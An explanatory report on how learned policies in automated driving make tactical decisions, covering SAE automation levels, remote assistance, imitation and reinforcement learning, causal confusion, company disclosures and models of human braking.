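# Opacity and human mediation of learned decisions in automated driving

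## Driving decisions, levels of automation and the people involved

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. An automated driving system (ADS) does all of it, within stated conditions and without human supervision. Its manoeuvres increasingly come from a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path or a control command.

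A remote worker can influence the driving decisions of a car with nobody in it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi that had stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

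### The driving task

Standards bodies call a driver's moment-to-moment work the dynamic driving task. *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operational and tactical functions that safe driving in traffic requires in real time. The terms "operational" and "tactical" follow the psychologist John Michon, who sorted driving functions by timescale in 1985. Operational decisions, such as braking for a hazard that has just appeared, take milliseconds, while tactical ones, such as judging whether a gap in traffic is long enough to pull into, take seconds. Strategic decisions, such as which route to take across town, fall outside the task because a passenger or fleet operator can make them before the car moves.

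Watching the road is as much a part of driving as steering is. The entry *dynamic driving task* in an international vocabulary for transport systems lists it alongside speed control, planning manoeuvres and making the vehicle conspicuous to others. People do all of this at once, and much of it without noticing. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, observes that most drivers handle the controls from muscle memory, while a conventionally programmed computer needs a great deal of calculation to do the same.

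The Austin car faced a tactical choice, to wait or to go. In older designs, an engineer could say which part of the software made such choices, because separate modules handled perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end system uses one trained model for the whole chain from sensor data to planned motion. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes such models as turning camera images and other inputs into steering angles and acceleration commands. The car still makes tactical decisions in the sense that it pulls out or holds back, but there may be no component that an engineer can inspect to find the judgement about the gap.

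### Who watches and who takes over

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary for dividing the work between person and machine. This engineering standard sorts driving automation into six levels. Only two facts about a level affect who is responsible for a decision: who must watch the road while the feature is on, and who must act when the feature cannot continue.

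| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the feature cannot carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 No Driving Automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 Driver Assistance | The driver | The driver |
| 2 Partial Driving Automation | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 Conditional Driving Automation | The ADS | A person who takes over when the ADS asks |
| 4 High Driving Automation | The ADS, within set conditions | The ADS |
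| 5 Full Driving Automation | The ADS, wherever a person could drive | The ADS |

SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1. From here on, this report follows the wider usage, in which the term means a Level 2 system, one that steers and controls speed while a person supervises and remains the driver. UN Regulation No. 171, which governs such systems, also classifies them as Level 2 in the text published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database.

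An automated driving system (ADS) begins at Level 3. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for such systems (UN News, 2026), a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The drafts start at Level 3 and leave driver assistance to other instruments, according to a law firm's overview, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

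A level of automation applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. The level reflects the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what that person does, and does not measure how well the car drives. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

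Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows that a system's level of automation can be a poor guide to its driving ability. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the car steers, brakes, chooses lanes and handles junctions all the way to a destination the driver picks, while the driver watches and stands ready to intervene. Tesla used the same end-to-end architecture in its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025. The industry informally calls the supervised product "L2++", which doesn't correspond to any SAE level. Nebot and Berrio Perez also write that the car performs 100% of the driving task. This seems too generous, because if watching the road is part of the task, the driver is still doing some of it.

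SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 as the main change that year. At Level 3, a person may look away but must still notice an alert or an obvious vehicle failure and then take over driving. At Level 4, nobody has to be available to take over. For this reason, the International Transport Forum reserves the term "automated vehicle" for Levels 4 and 5, although SAE also defines a Level 3 system as an automated driving system (ADS).

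Waymo describes the system in the Austin car as Level 4, which the NTSB summarises as driving without human intervention inside restricted areas or conditions. A Level 4 car can still ask a person for remote assistance, which is information or advice given from afar to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. The adviser performs no part of the driving task, so asking for help does not change the level. Level 4 therefore means that nobody has to take over the driving, though a person may still influence what the car does next.

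### Where a system may drive, and how it stops

Every feature below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, lighting and other conditions in which its developer designed it to work. One feature might cover dry motorways by day, and another might cover the streets of a few city districts. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Waymo began its Austin service in a bounded area and widened it as operating data came in. The developer sets these limits, and the ADS should be able to recognise whether the vehicle is within them.

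If fog suddenly puts a car outside its domain, a supervising driver drives, while a Level 3 system asks its user to take over. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a user to take over, so it has to bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains the term roughly as where a vehicle stops, and what it does once stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue.

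The minimal risk condition depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the example of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might do better to stop where it is.

The new UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is perhaps more accurate, since a car stopped in a live traffic lane is still a hazard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the guidance that accompanies those rules, notes that they specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where. The vehicle could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next exit or in the nearest parking spot. Under SAE International's *ADS guidance and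 interpretation* (2026), another proposal for the same guidance, features must aim for a safe place that traffic rules allow, whether or not they have a human fallback.

Even abandoning a trip involves a tactical decision by the ADS. Remote assistance exists partly to prevent abandoned trips. The online glossary *Automated Driving Roles* describes a remote assistant as someone who supplies information or advice so that the trip can continue.

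### Written rules and learned rules

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. A programmer can write that rule in code almost word for word: if a school bus is ahead and its signals are active, hold the brake. Anyone who can read the code can find the rule, see which conditions trigger it and change it. If the car fails to stop, an engineer can check whether the software missed the bus, missed the signals or gave another rule priority.

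Hand-written driving code needs a great many rules because roads produce an effectively endless supply of rare situations, which engineers call the long tail. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that teams can spend years adding rules for cases that people handle by intuition. This is the main reason a policy that learns its rules from examples is attractive. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that when Tesla released version 12 of its system in 2024, a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

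A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns sensor data into a driving command, and the weights determine how strongly each piece of data counts at every step. Before training, the output is useless. Training compares the network's command for a recorded moment of driving with what the human driver did, then shifts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. If the driver steered five degrees to the left and the network produced two, the adjustment moves the output a little closer to five. This process repeats an enormous number of times with other recordings.

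Training usually begins with imitation learning, in which a policy copies recordings of human drivers. A policy that only copies will be weak in situations with few recordings, such as rare emergencies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy drives through difficult situations, many of them simulated, and receives a numerical reward for results that the developers want. Nebot and Berrio Perez give wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions as examples. They argue that this stage can make a policy drive better than the people it copied, though they concede that badly chosen rewards or unrealistic simulation can prevent these gains in real driving.

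If the finished network stops for school buses, it is because training produced weights that reproduce, or earn reward for, stopping in similar scenes, not because anyone wrote a rule about school buses. The network might be responding to the flashing lights, the yellow paint or other stopped cars, and a person reading the weights could not tell which. This is the root of opacity, which means that people cannot work out from a system's design or records why it made a particular decision.

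Correcting a learned rule also differs from correcting a written one. Developers have no line of code to edit, so they collect or simulate more examples, retrain the model, and check that the new version has not become worse at something else. The International Transport Forum warns that AI-based code may rewrite itself in use, so that a vehicle no longer matches the one that was certified. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a different practice, in which the fleet sends selected data back to the company, which retrains the model and sends a new version to the cars. On their account, the policy changes from one release to the next, so an investigator can at least ask which release was driving.

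### The people in the chain

A learned decision, then, carries the marks of several people's choices. Human mediation is the name for a person's part in it, and four roles matter most:

- Developers choose the recordings, the rewards and the operational design domain, long before the car meets the situation.
- A supervising driver sits behind the wheel of a car with driver assistance, watches the road and corrects the system at any moment.
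- A fallback user need not watch the road but must take over when the ADS asks.
- A remote assistant sends information or advice from afar while the ADS goes on driving.

A remote driver performs the driving task by steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from a distance. Definitions of the roles vary slightly between rulebooks. *Automated Driving Roles* records that the UN rules require the fallback user to be inside the vehicle, while SAE's vocabulary also allows a remote one. The roles differ far more in how far a mistake reaches. A supervising driver's mistake affects one car for a few seconds, whereas a developer's poor choice of reward reaches every vehicle that runs the release.

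Under traditional road law, authorities approve the vehicle and license the driver separately. The International Transport Forum argues that neither system suits a vehicle that drives itself, because AI systems have "fundamentally different decision-making processes from humans". Yet in the same study it calls the overall process of automated driving roughly similar to human driving. Both claims can be true, because people and machines all perceive, plan and act, and the difference would lie in how they get from one step to the next. This leaves open how large the difference is and on which manoeuvres it shows.

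These decisions also raise the question of who is responsible for them. The worker who typed "No" in Michigan, the company that used the system and the engineers who trained it all contributed to the car's passing the bus, but none of them was driving in the ordinary sense.

It is hard to judge whether such a system is safe enough. An examiner grants a licence after watching a candidate drive for a short while, and trusts that the rest of their driving will be acceptable. That trust depends on presuming that the candidate sees and reasons much as other people do, which an examiner has no grounds to presume about a learned policy.

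## How a learned policy chooses a manoeuvre

Engineers know the steps by which a learned policy produces a path, whether or not it reasons as a person does. Suppose a driverless car on a two-way street comes up behind a double-parked delivery van. It can wait or cross the centre line to go round. Whatever its design, the car turns sensor readings into an internal representation of the scene, produces one or more candidate paths, and follows one of them. Designs differ in how much of this process a person could inspect.

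### Three designs and a parked van

In a modular system, the perception module finds the van in the sensor data and records it as an object with a type, position, size and speed. The prediction module, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. A typical planner generates many candidate paths, including one that stops behind the van. It gives each path a penalty for delay, closeness to obstacles and crossing the line, and selects the one with the lowest penalty for the control module to carry out.

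In a modular design, an engineer can read what each module passed to the next. If the car sat behind the van for five minutes, the record might show that the perception module had classified the van as queuing in traffic, and that the planner had responded correctly to that wrong classification. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consider this traceability the strength of modular design and the accumulation of errors from one module to the next its weakness. The modules may also contain trained networks, so the record shows what a module produced but not always why.

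The handovers also lose information. A planner that receives "van, stationary" has no information about the courier walking back with an empty trolley unless somebody created a field for it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, similarly argues in a conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), that boundaries between modules are convenient for developers but become bottlenecks for the system.

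An end-to-end system removes those boundaries. In Elluswamy's illustration, which he told his audience was not Tesla's exact configuration, 30 seconds of history and the input from seven cameras enter the network as roughly two billion tokens, small chunks of data that the network handles as single units. The network outputs two tokens, the next steering value and the next acceleration value. The Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026), in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*, gives the figures from his slides: 36 frames a second, five million pixels a frame, cut into blocks of five pixels by five. These figures give about 1.5 billion tokens, so maps, motion data and sound presumably supply some of the rest.

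Inside the model, the van is represented by a pattern across a very large array of numbers, and no single number has to represent "van". Some end-to-end models output several candidate paths with scores, which an engineer can compare, but others output only the next steering and acceleration values. At 36 outputs a second, a ten-second pass round the van consists of 360 small commands, none of which is the decision to pass.

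Developers can recover some visibility by training the network to produce other outputs alongside the driving command. Elluswamy lists vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. If a car parks too close to its neighbour, he says, engineers can check whether the network got the geometry wrong. These outputs are useful for debugging, but they're weaker evidence than a modular system's record. A modular planner has to work from the recorded position of a van, whereas an end-to-end network can display the van correctly and steer based on something else.

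A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces text as well as a path or command. Developers build it on a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, so it has general knowledge, for example that a courier with a trolley will probably come back to the van. It may produce a reasoning trace, for instance that the van is double-parked, the oncoming lane is clear and the car should pass on the left. 天天值得买 describes a Tesla example in which the model writes questions and answers about a road closure and gives the left-pointing detour sign as the reason for turning left.

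| Stage | Modular system | End-to-end system | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Recorded images and other readings | The same | The same, plus any text prompt |
| Internal representation | A list of objects with positions and speeds | Arrays of numbers, plus any side outputs the developers added | Arrays of numbers, plus text about the scene |
| Candidate paths | Every path and its cost | Several scored paths in some models, none in others | As in an end-to-end system, sometimes with alternatives in words |
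| Chosen path | The path and the cost terms that decided it | The path or command alone | The path or command and a stated reason |

The stated reason may be the least reliable entry in the table, even though it seems the most informative. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites results from a test called CausalDriveBench, in which models' accuracy on questions about cause and effect did not correlate with the accuracy of the paths they predicted.

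### Copying human drivers

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which looks for the policy that solves this problem:

π̂ = arg min over π of E[ ℓ(π(s), a) ], with (s, a) drawn from D

Here *s* is a situation as the sensors recorded it, *a* is what the human driver did, π(*s*) is what the policy would do, and *D* is the collection of recordings. The function ℓ measures the difference between the two actions, for example as the squared difference in steering angle, and E is the average over the recordings. Training searches for the policy whose actions differ least, on average, from those of the human drivers.

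Averaging recorded paths can produce an unsafe one. If half the recorded drivers waited behind the van and half swung out to pass it, the single path with the smallest squared difference from the recordings lies between the two, which could take the car into the van's rear corner. Many current models therefore predict a spread of possible paths instead of one. *CausalDrive* (2026) identifies a related ambiguity, which is that a recorded path reflects both where the driver meant to go and how that person likes to drive, and different combinations of the two can produce nearly the same path. A gentle drift to the left might be a timid driver starting to pass or a relaxed one moving over to see ahead.

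A more serious problem is that the average covers only situations that the recorded drivers got into. Suppose the policy steers out slightly late and ends up closer to the van than any recorded driver was. It has no example of how to recover, so its next command is less reliable, and errors compound as the car moves further from anything in the recordings.

An idealised case shows the size of this effect. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε = 0.001 at each step and the manoeuvre lasts T = 100 steps. If every error stays isolated, the expected number of wrong steps is εT, or 0.1. In the worst case, a single error takes the car into an unfamiliar situation and every later step is wrong too. An error at step 1 then spoils all 100 steps, and an error at step 50 spoils 51. Summed over all steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, or about 5. Theorists drop the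 factor of one half and call this growth of order εT², which here is 10. Doubling T doubles εT and quadruples εT².

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the worst-case result in 2010. Ordinary lane-keeping does far better than this, because the recordings contain plenty of cars a few centimetres off their line. Passing a van with traffic coming the other way leaves less margin, because there are fewer recordings of it and less room. At 36 commands a second, a hundred steps take less than three seconds.

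Early builders of such systems met the problem in practice. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace camera-only steering from the 2004 system DAVE to its 2016 successor, both limited to fairly simple roads. Nvidia's engineers gave the 2016 car extra cameras on the left and right, and paired their images with the steering that would bring a car in that position back to the centre, so the training data included recoveries that no driver had performed. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon had proposed a more general remedy in 2011. In their method, the policy drives and an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches. The expert's answers are added to the recordings, and the policy is trained again. Under suitable conditions, this brings the growth of errors back to roughly εT.

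Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving, started in a similar way. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a safety driver occasionally corrected its first demonstration system. With under 40 hours of driving data that employees had recorded around Cambridge, a model could soon go round the block and respond to traffic lights.

### Training on the policy's own driving

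Expert corrections are slow to collect, and collecting them on the road with a half-trained policy risks collisions, so developers mostly use simulation. It matters whether the simulated world reacts to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation, which replays recorded data, to stepping into a video in which the traffic does not respond to what the car does. If the policy pulls out earlier than the recorded driver did, an oncoming cyclist in the replay keeps riding as recorded. In closed-loop simulation, the cyclist brakes or swerves, and the policy's next input reflects what it has just done.

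*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes closed-loop training for a policy that later drove real cars. The training uses two kinds of simulator. One re-renders recorded video from the position the simulated car has reached. The other is a world model, a trained network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the policy's latest action. Because the recording shows where the human driver went next, a supervising model can compute a way back from wherever the policy has strayed, which gives the policy a demonstration of recovery without a person supplying one.

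Reinforcement learning goes further and drops the human example. Atakishiyev and colleagues set out the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Each *r* is the reward at one step, and γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) determines how much rewards at later steps count. In simulation, the policy passes the van early, late, fast, slowly or not at all. Training then adjusts the policy's weights to make the behaviours that received more reward more likely.

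*Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an idea of the scale of training in academic work. The policy first trained on 100,000 imagined episodes inside a world model, each six steps (three seconds) long. It then drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where training compared six parallel attempts at the same scenario. This second stage seems justified because passing a van takes longer than three seconds. An imagined episode could end with the car still on the wrong side of the road, before the reward could reflect how the pass turned out. The physical test used a small automated guided vehicle, so it provides little evidence of how the policy would perform in traffic.

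A policy can also learn the simulator's mistakes. If simulated oncoming drivers always give way, the policy is rewarded for pulling out in front of them, and it may keep doing so until it meets a real driver who doesn't give way. Companies respond that their simulators are realistic, but outsiders have little means of checking. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, using its own method of comparing simulated and real drives. Waymo cites internal benchmarks for its generative simulator, which can start from a real recording and continue into invented events such as avoiding a wrong-way driver (Waymo, 2026). Raquel Urtasun, who runs Waabi, told Axios that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. Her proposal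 is sensible whether or not Waabi's own score is accurate.

### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can copy human actions accurately while relying on the wrong cues. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic example, in which the training images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. When a hazard makes the driver brake, the light comes on and the driver keeps braking for a while, so in the recordings a lit light is an excellent predictor of braking in the next moment. A policy that relies on the light scores well on recorded data, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy won't begin to brake.

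Researchers call this causal confusion. Pim de Haan and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2019 with experiments on simulated control tasks and video games. Imitating policies that could also observe the player's previous action played worse than those that could not. This suggests that adding sensors or history does not always help a policy.

Driving policies trained by imitation often suffer from what engineers call the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat its last action. A car standing behind a van is nearly always still standing there a tenth of a second later, so a policy that repeats itself will match the human driver in almost every frame but miss the crucial one in which the driver decides to go. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), the developers of ChauffeurNet, an early imitation system, hid the car's past motion at random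 during training so that the policy could not rely on it. Other researchers have since turned to closed-loop reinforcement learning, with rewards designed to favour real causes. This approach is plausible because a policy that never pulls out earns no reward for progress.

These remedies have not solved the problem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* calls it a persistent challenge, and a year later *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* describes shortcut learning as still unsolved in end-to-end driving. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) aimed to tackle two main difficulties with a new training recipe, and the copycat problem was one of them. Researchers continue to propose other remedies, including *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look, and *CausalVAD* (2026), which applies methods from causal inference.

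Most of these works propose a solution, which is some reason to stress the problem. They also test research models, usually on public benchmarks, so their results cannot establish how often a Waymo or a Tesla responds to the wrong cue. But the companies do take the risk seriously. Elluswamy described the danger of a network braking because tree branches are shaking, and called finding the correct causal mapping from two billion tokens to two "incredibly challenging". His main answer was more data from more varied situations. This breaks many accidental links, since branches also shake when nobody brakes, but it will not break one that holds almost everywhere, like the link between standing still now and standing still a moment later.

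### What people decide during training

People have to choose the terms *D*, ℓ and *r* in the two formulas before training can start, and these choices include much of the judgement about passing vans.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first stage that uses a curated set of good driving by competent people, so a developer has to decide what good driving is and whose to copy. If the chosen drivers leave cyclists only half a metre when squeezing past vans, the policy will too. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on manual driving for examples, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A separate model called the Critic flags poor behaviour in the driverless mileage, and the company generates better alternatives for the next round of training. A habit the Critic does not flag can therefore pass from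 one release to the next, even if no human driver ever showed it.

How developers select training data matters as much as how much they collect. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reports that the company's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which automated pipelines pick the most valuable samples. KE:SAI writes that Nvidia trained its Alpamayo 1 model on 80,000 hours of driving, probably chosen from more than a million. If so, the selection excluded more than 90% of those hours. If the selected data includes too few clips of drivers waiting patiently behind vans, the policy will rarely wait, even if many drivers in the original recordings did.

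Labelling is now partly automatic; Waymo, for example, uses software to categorise its data. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that developers can also use the moments when a supervising driver takes over, instead of labelling every frame. These takeovers reflect the driver's comfort as well as the car's safety. A nervous driver who grabs the wheel halfway past the van labels a sound manoeuvre as bad, and if enough drivers do so, the policy will learn to stay behind the van.

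A developer's values affect a learned policy most directly through the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward deducts one point for each second of delay, five for crossing the centre line and 100,000 for a collision. Waiting 20 seconds for the van to move loses 20 points. If passing the van carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a collision, it loses an expected 15 points, five for crossing the line and 10 for the collision risk, so training favours passing. If the developer raises the collision penalty to 200,000, passing loses an expected 25 points and training favours waiting, even though the street is unchanged.

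Elluswamy describes a real case of the same kind, in which a Tesla came to a large puddle and, with a long clear view ahead, went round it through the oncoming lane. He argues that driving is full of such small value judgements and that nobody can write them all down as code. He is probably right, but the people who select the examples and set the rewards still make these judgements, in a form that is harder to find afterwards.

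Some choices are made after training. Release notes for version 15 of Tesla's system, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe speed profiles that drivers can select and a feature that slows the car for speed cameras. If a driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car will no longer slow down there.

### What the companies have published

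Waymo has described its design in more detail than most. One part of its model, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A second part, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, when a vehicle is on fire ahead, this second part can signal that the car should turn round even though the lane beside the fire is physically clear. According to the 2026 post, such models are too slow and too weak on spatial detail to control the car, so they supply hints. A component called the World Decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Waymo first trains large versions of these models, then distils them by training smaller models, which run on the car's own computer, to reproduce their behaviour.

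Waymo's system falls between a modular design and a pure end-to-end one. Its parts exchange learned arrays of numbers and train together, but they also produce explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest head start.

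Waymo warns in its 2026 post that without a strong Critic the driving model would be "grading its own homework", but it explains in its 2025 post that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. A gap in that model, such as a poor representation of couriers on foot, could appear in all three. Neither post gives the size of the models, the mix of training data, the weights in the reward or how often the onboard layer rejects a path.

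Tesla describes its approach as "end-to-end pixels-to-actuation". Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) reports that the model that outputs driving actions has three billion parameters (weights). A separate model of about one billion parameters uses the same processed camera data to draw the street on the driver's screen. A driver who sees a van rendered correctly on the screen therefore learns something about the shared camera processing, but much less about how the driving model used that data.

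Tesla omits different kinds of information than Waymo does. It says that version 15 improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that it doesn't share the baseline. Elluswamy told his audience that he would not bore them with the details of how Tesla finds its interesting clips, though those details would show which drivers the car imitates.

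Wayve also uses an end-to-end system, but it works with a range of sensors, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. Wayve began supervised rides with Uber in London in September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) reports that Wayve's network produces a "safety map" of the scene and identifies safe paths on it. It is unclear from this description whether the map can rule out a path or is just another output of the same network. Nissan plans to use the system in a van in Japan by March 2028 but is still assessing Wayve's approach to safety. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, describes GAIA-3, a world model that Wayve built for evaluation. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that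 he wants to spread the cost of one large model over many manufacturers. If he succeeds, one team's choice of reward would affect how several brands of car behave around a parked van.

Nvidia sells chips and software to carmakers, and its *Reinventing Autonomy With Reasoning AI* presents the field as moving from separate components to end-to-end models that reason. Its Alpamayo models produce a reasoning trace along with a path. Anyone can download the weights of Alpamayo 1 and the code to run it, then see how it responds to a scene such as a parked van. However, KE:SAI notes that Nvidia has released neither the training data nor the training recipe, so outsiders can observe what the model does but cannot trace a pattern in its behaviour to the clips that produced it.

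KE:SAI published a model with its data, code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures. The model is small, with 68 million parameters, uses only cameras and trains in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It still scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. Results in a simulator may not carry over to real roads, and a research model may behave differently from a commercial one. But a sceptic could remove every clip of a driver passing a parked vehicle from the training data, retrain the model and test what it does behind a parked van.

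## How human drivers judge, and where learned policies differ

A human driver who comes up behind the double-parked van also turns a view of the street into an action, and nobody can observe that process directly either. Psychologists have inferred a good deal about it from experiments, mostly on the simpler case of a driver braking because the car in front slows down.

### How a driver comes to brake

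Drivers respond sooner when the gap is short or the car ahead brakes hard, so fixed reaction times fit the evidence poorly. An older account treats reaction time as a property of the driver, whose brain takes a set time to detect a stimulus, identify it and choose a response before the foot moves. In 2000 the psychologist Marc Green proposed typical values of about 0.7 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as a car cutting in. Another problem with fixed values is that it is unclear when to start timing. For example, a driver following another car towards a red light expects its brake lights to come on, and may have slowed down already.

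Newer theories start from what the driver expects. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats surprise as a violation of expectations, for example about what another road user will do. Brake lights are surprising on an otherwise empty motorway but hardly so at a red signal. On this view, the driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up.

Much of that evidence comes from looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina. The psychologist David Lee showed in the 1970s that looming can tell a driver the time-to-collision, which is the object's visual angle divided by the rate at which that angle is growing:

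τ = θ / θ̇

For a car of width *W* at distance *d*, the angle θ is roughly *W*/*d*. If the gap is closing at speed *v*, the angle grows at roughly *Wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels the width and leaves *d*/*v*, the time until the gap closes.

If the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away, and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the car spans an angle of 0.045 radians, growing at 0.01125 radians per second, so τ is four seconds. For a lorry 2.5 metres wide, both numbers are larger but τ is the same. The driver therefore doesn't need to know the object's size, distance or speed, as *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* points out. *Unifying Time to Contact Estimation and Collision Avoidance across Species* adds that τ is independent of size only if the angle and its growth rate are measured without noise,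 which real eyes can't do. The formula also assumes a constant closing speed, so if the car ahead is still braking, the driver has less than four seconds.

*Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues, 2021) tested how people notice that a gap is closing. The researchers showed 22 people the back of a car on a screen, sized as if it were 20 or 40 metres away, and asked them to press a key when it began to come closer. When the image grew slowly, people responded at a lower rate of growth than when it grew quickly. Researchers had long assumed that people respond once the rate of growth passes a fixed threshold, which cannot explain this result. It can be explained if people accumulate evidence over time, because an image growing at 0.1 degrees per second for two seconds then supplies as much evidence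 as one growing at 0.2 degrees per second for one second.

The model that fits this pattern is short:

dD = kθ̇ dt + σ dW

*D* is the evidence so far, *k* is the person's sensitivity to looming, and σ dW is random noise. The person responds when *D* reaches a set boundary. This model fitted all but one participant better than a noisy threshold did. The result matters in practice because experts in crash litigation have used the fixed threshold to argue over whether an attentive driver could have stopped.

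However, pressing a key in a laboratory is very different from driving. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over fixed delays or thresholds, but it did not consistently outperform other kinds of model, and most of the models were not tested on new data. The field is also small, with 23 of the 28 publications sharing an author with the review. The evidence for accumulation as the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that timing depends on how a situation develops, which is strong.

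Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Waymo, combined these ideas in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. In one simulation, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver behind it takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. The car covers 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds. The researchers tuned the model by hand, but its response times across many such simulations followed the trend in human data.

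### When the driver has to wait

Drivers take much longer to respond when they cannot tell what another car will do. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose and carry out evasive manoeuvres in a driving simulator. An oncoming car steered towards the participant's lane at one of three angles. Schumann and colleagues, who compared their own model with these results, report that people typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to react. When the car cut across steeply, most participants escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it came over only slightly, most steered towards the shoulder. At the middle angle, most crashed, although they had as much time as the others.

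*Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) calls this pattern stimulus–wait–response and warns against applying general reaction times to it. Waiting makes some sense because swerving early could put the driver in the path of a car that is returning to its own lane. In the model, drivers start by assuming that others will follow the rules, and drop that assumption only as evidence against it builds up. Letting the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans cut its collision rate at the middle angle from 82.3% to 51.6%. Faster planning would help a machine in the same position, but on these figures it would not remove the uncertainty about where the other car is going.

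### Judgements that go beyond reaction

A driver may slow down beside a row of parked cars with no child in sight, because the driver knows that children live on such streets and might run out without looking. A theory of braking based on looming explains little of this behavior, since nothing is looming yet.

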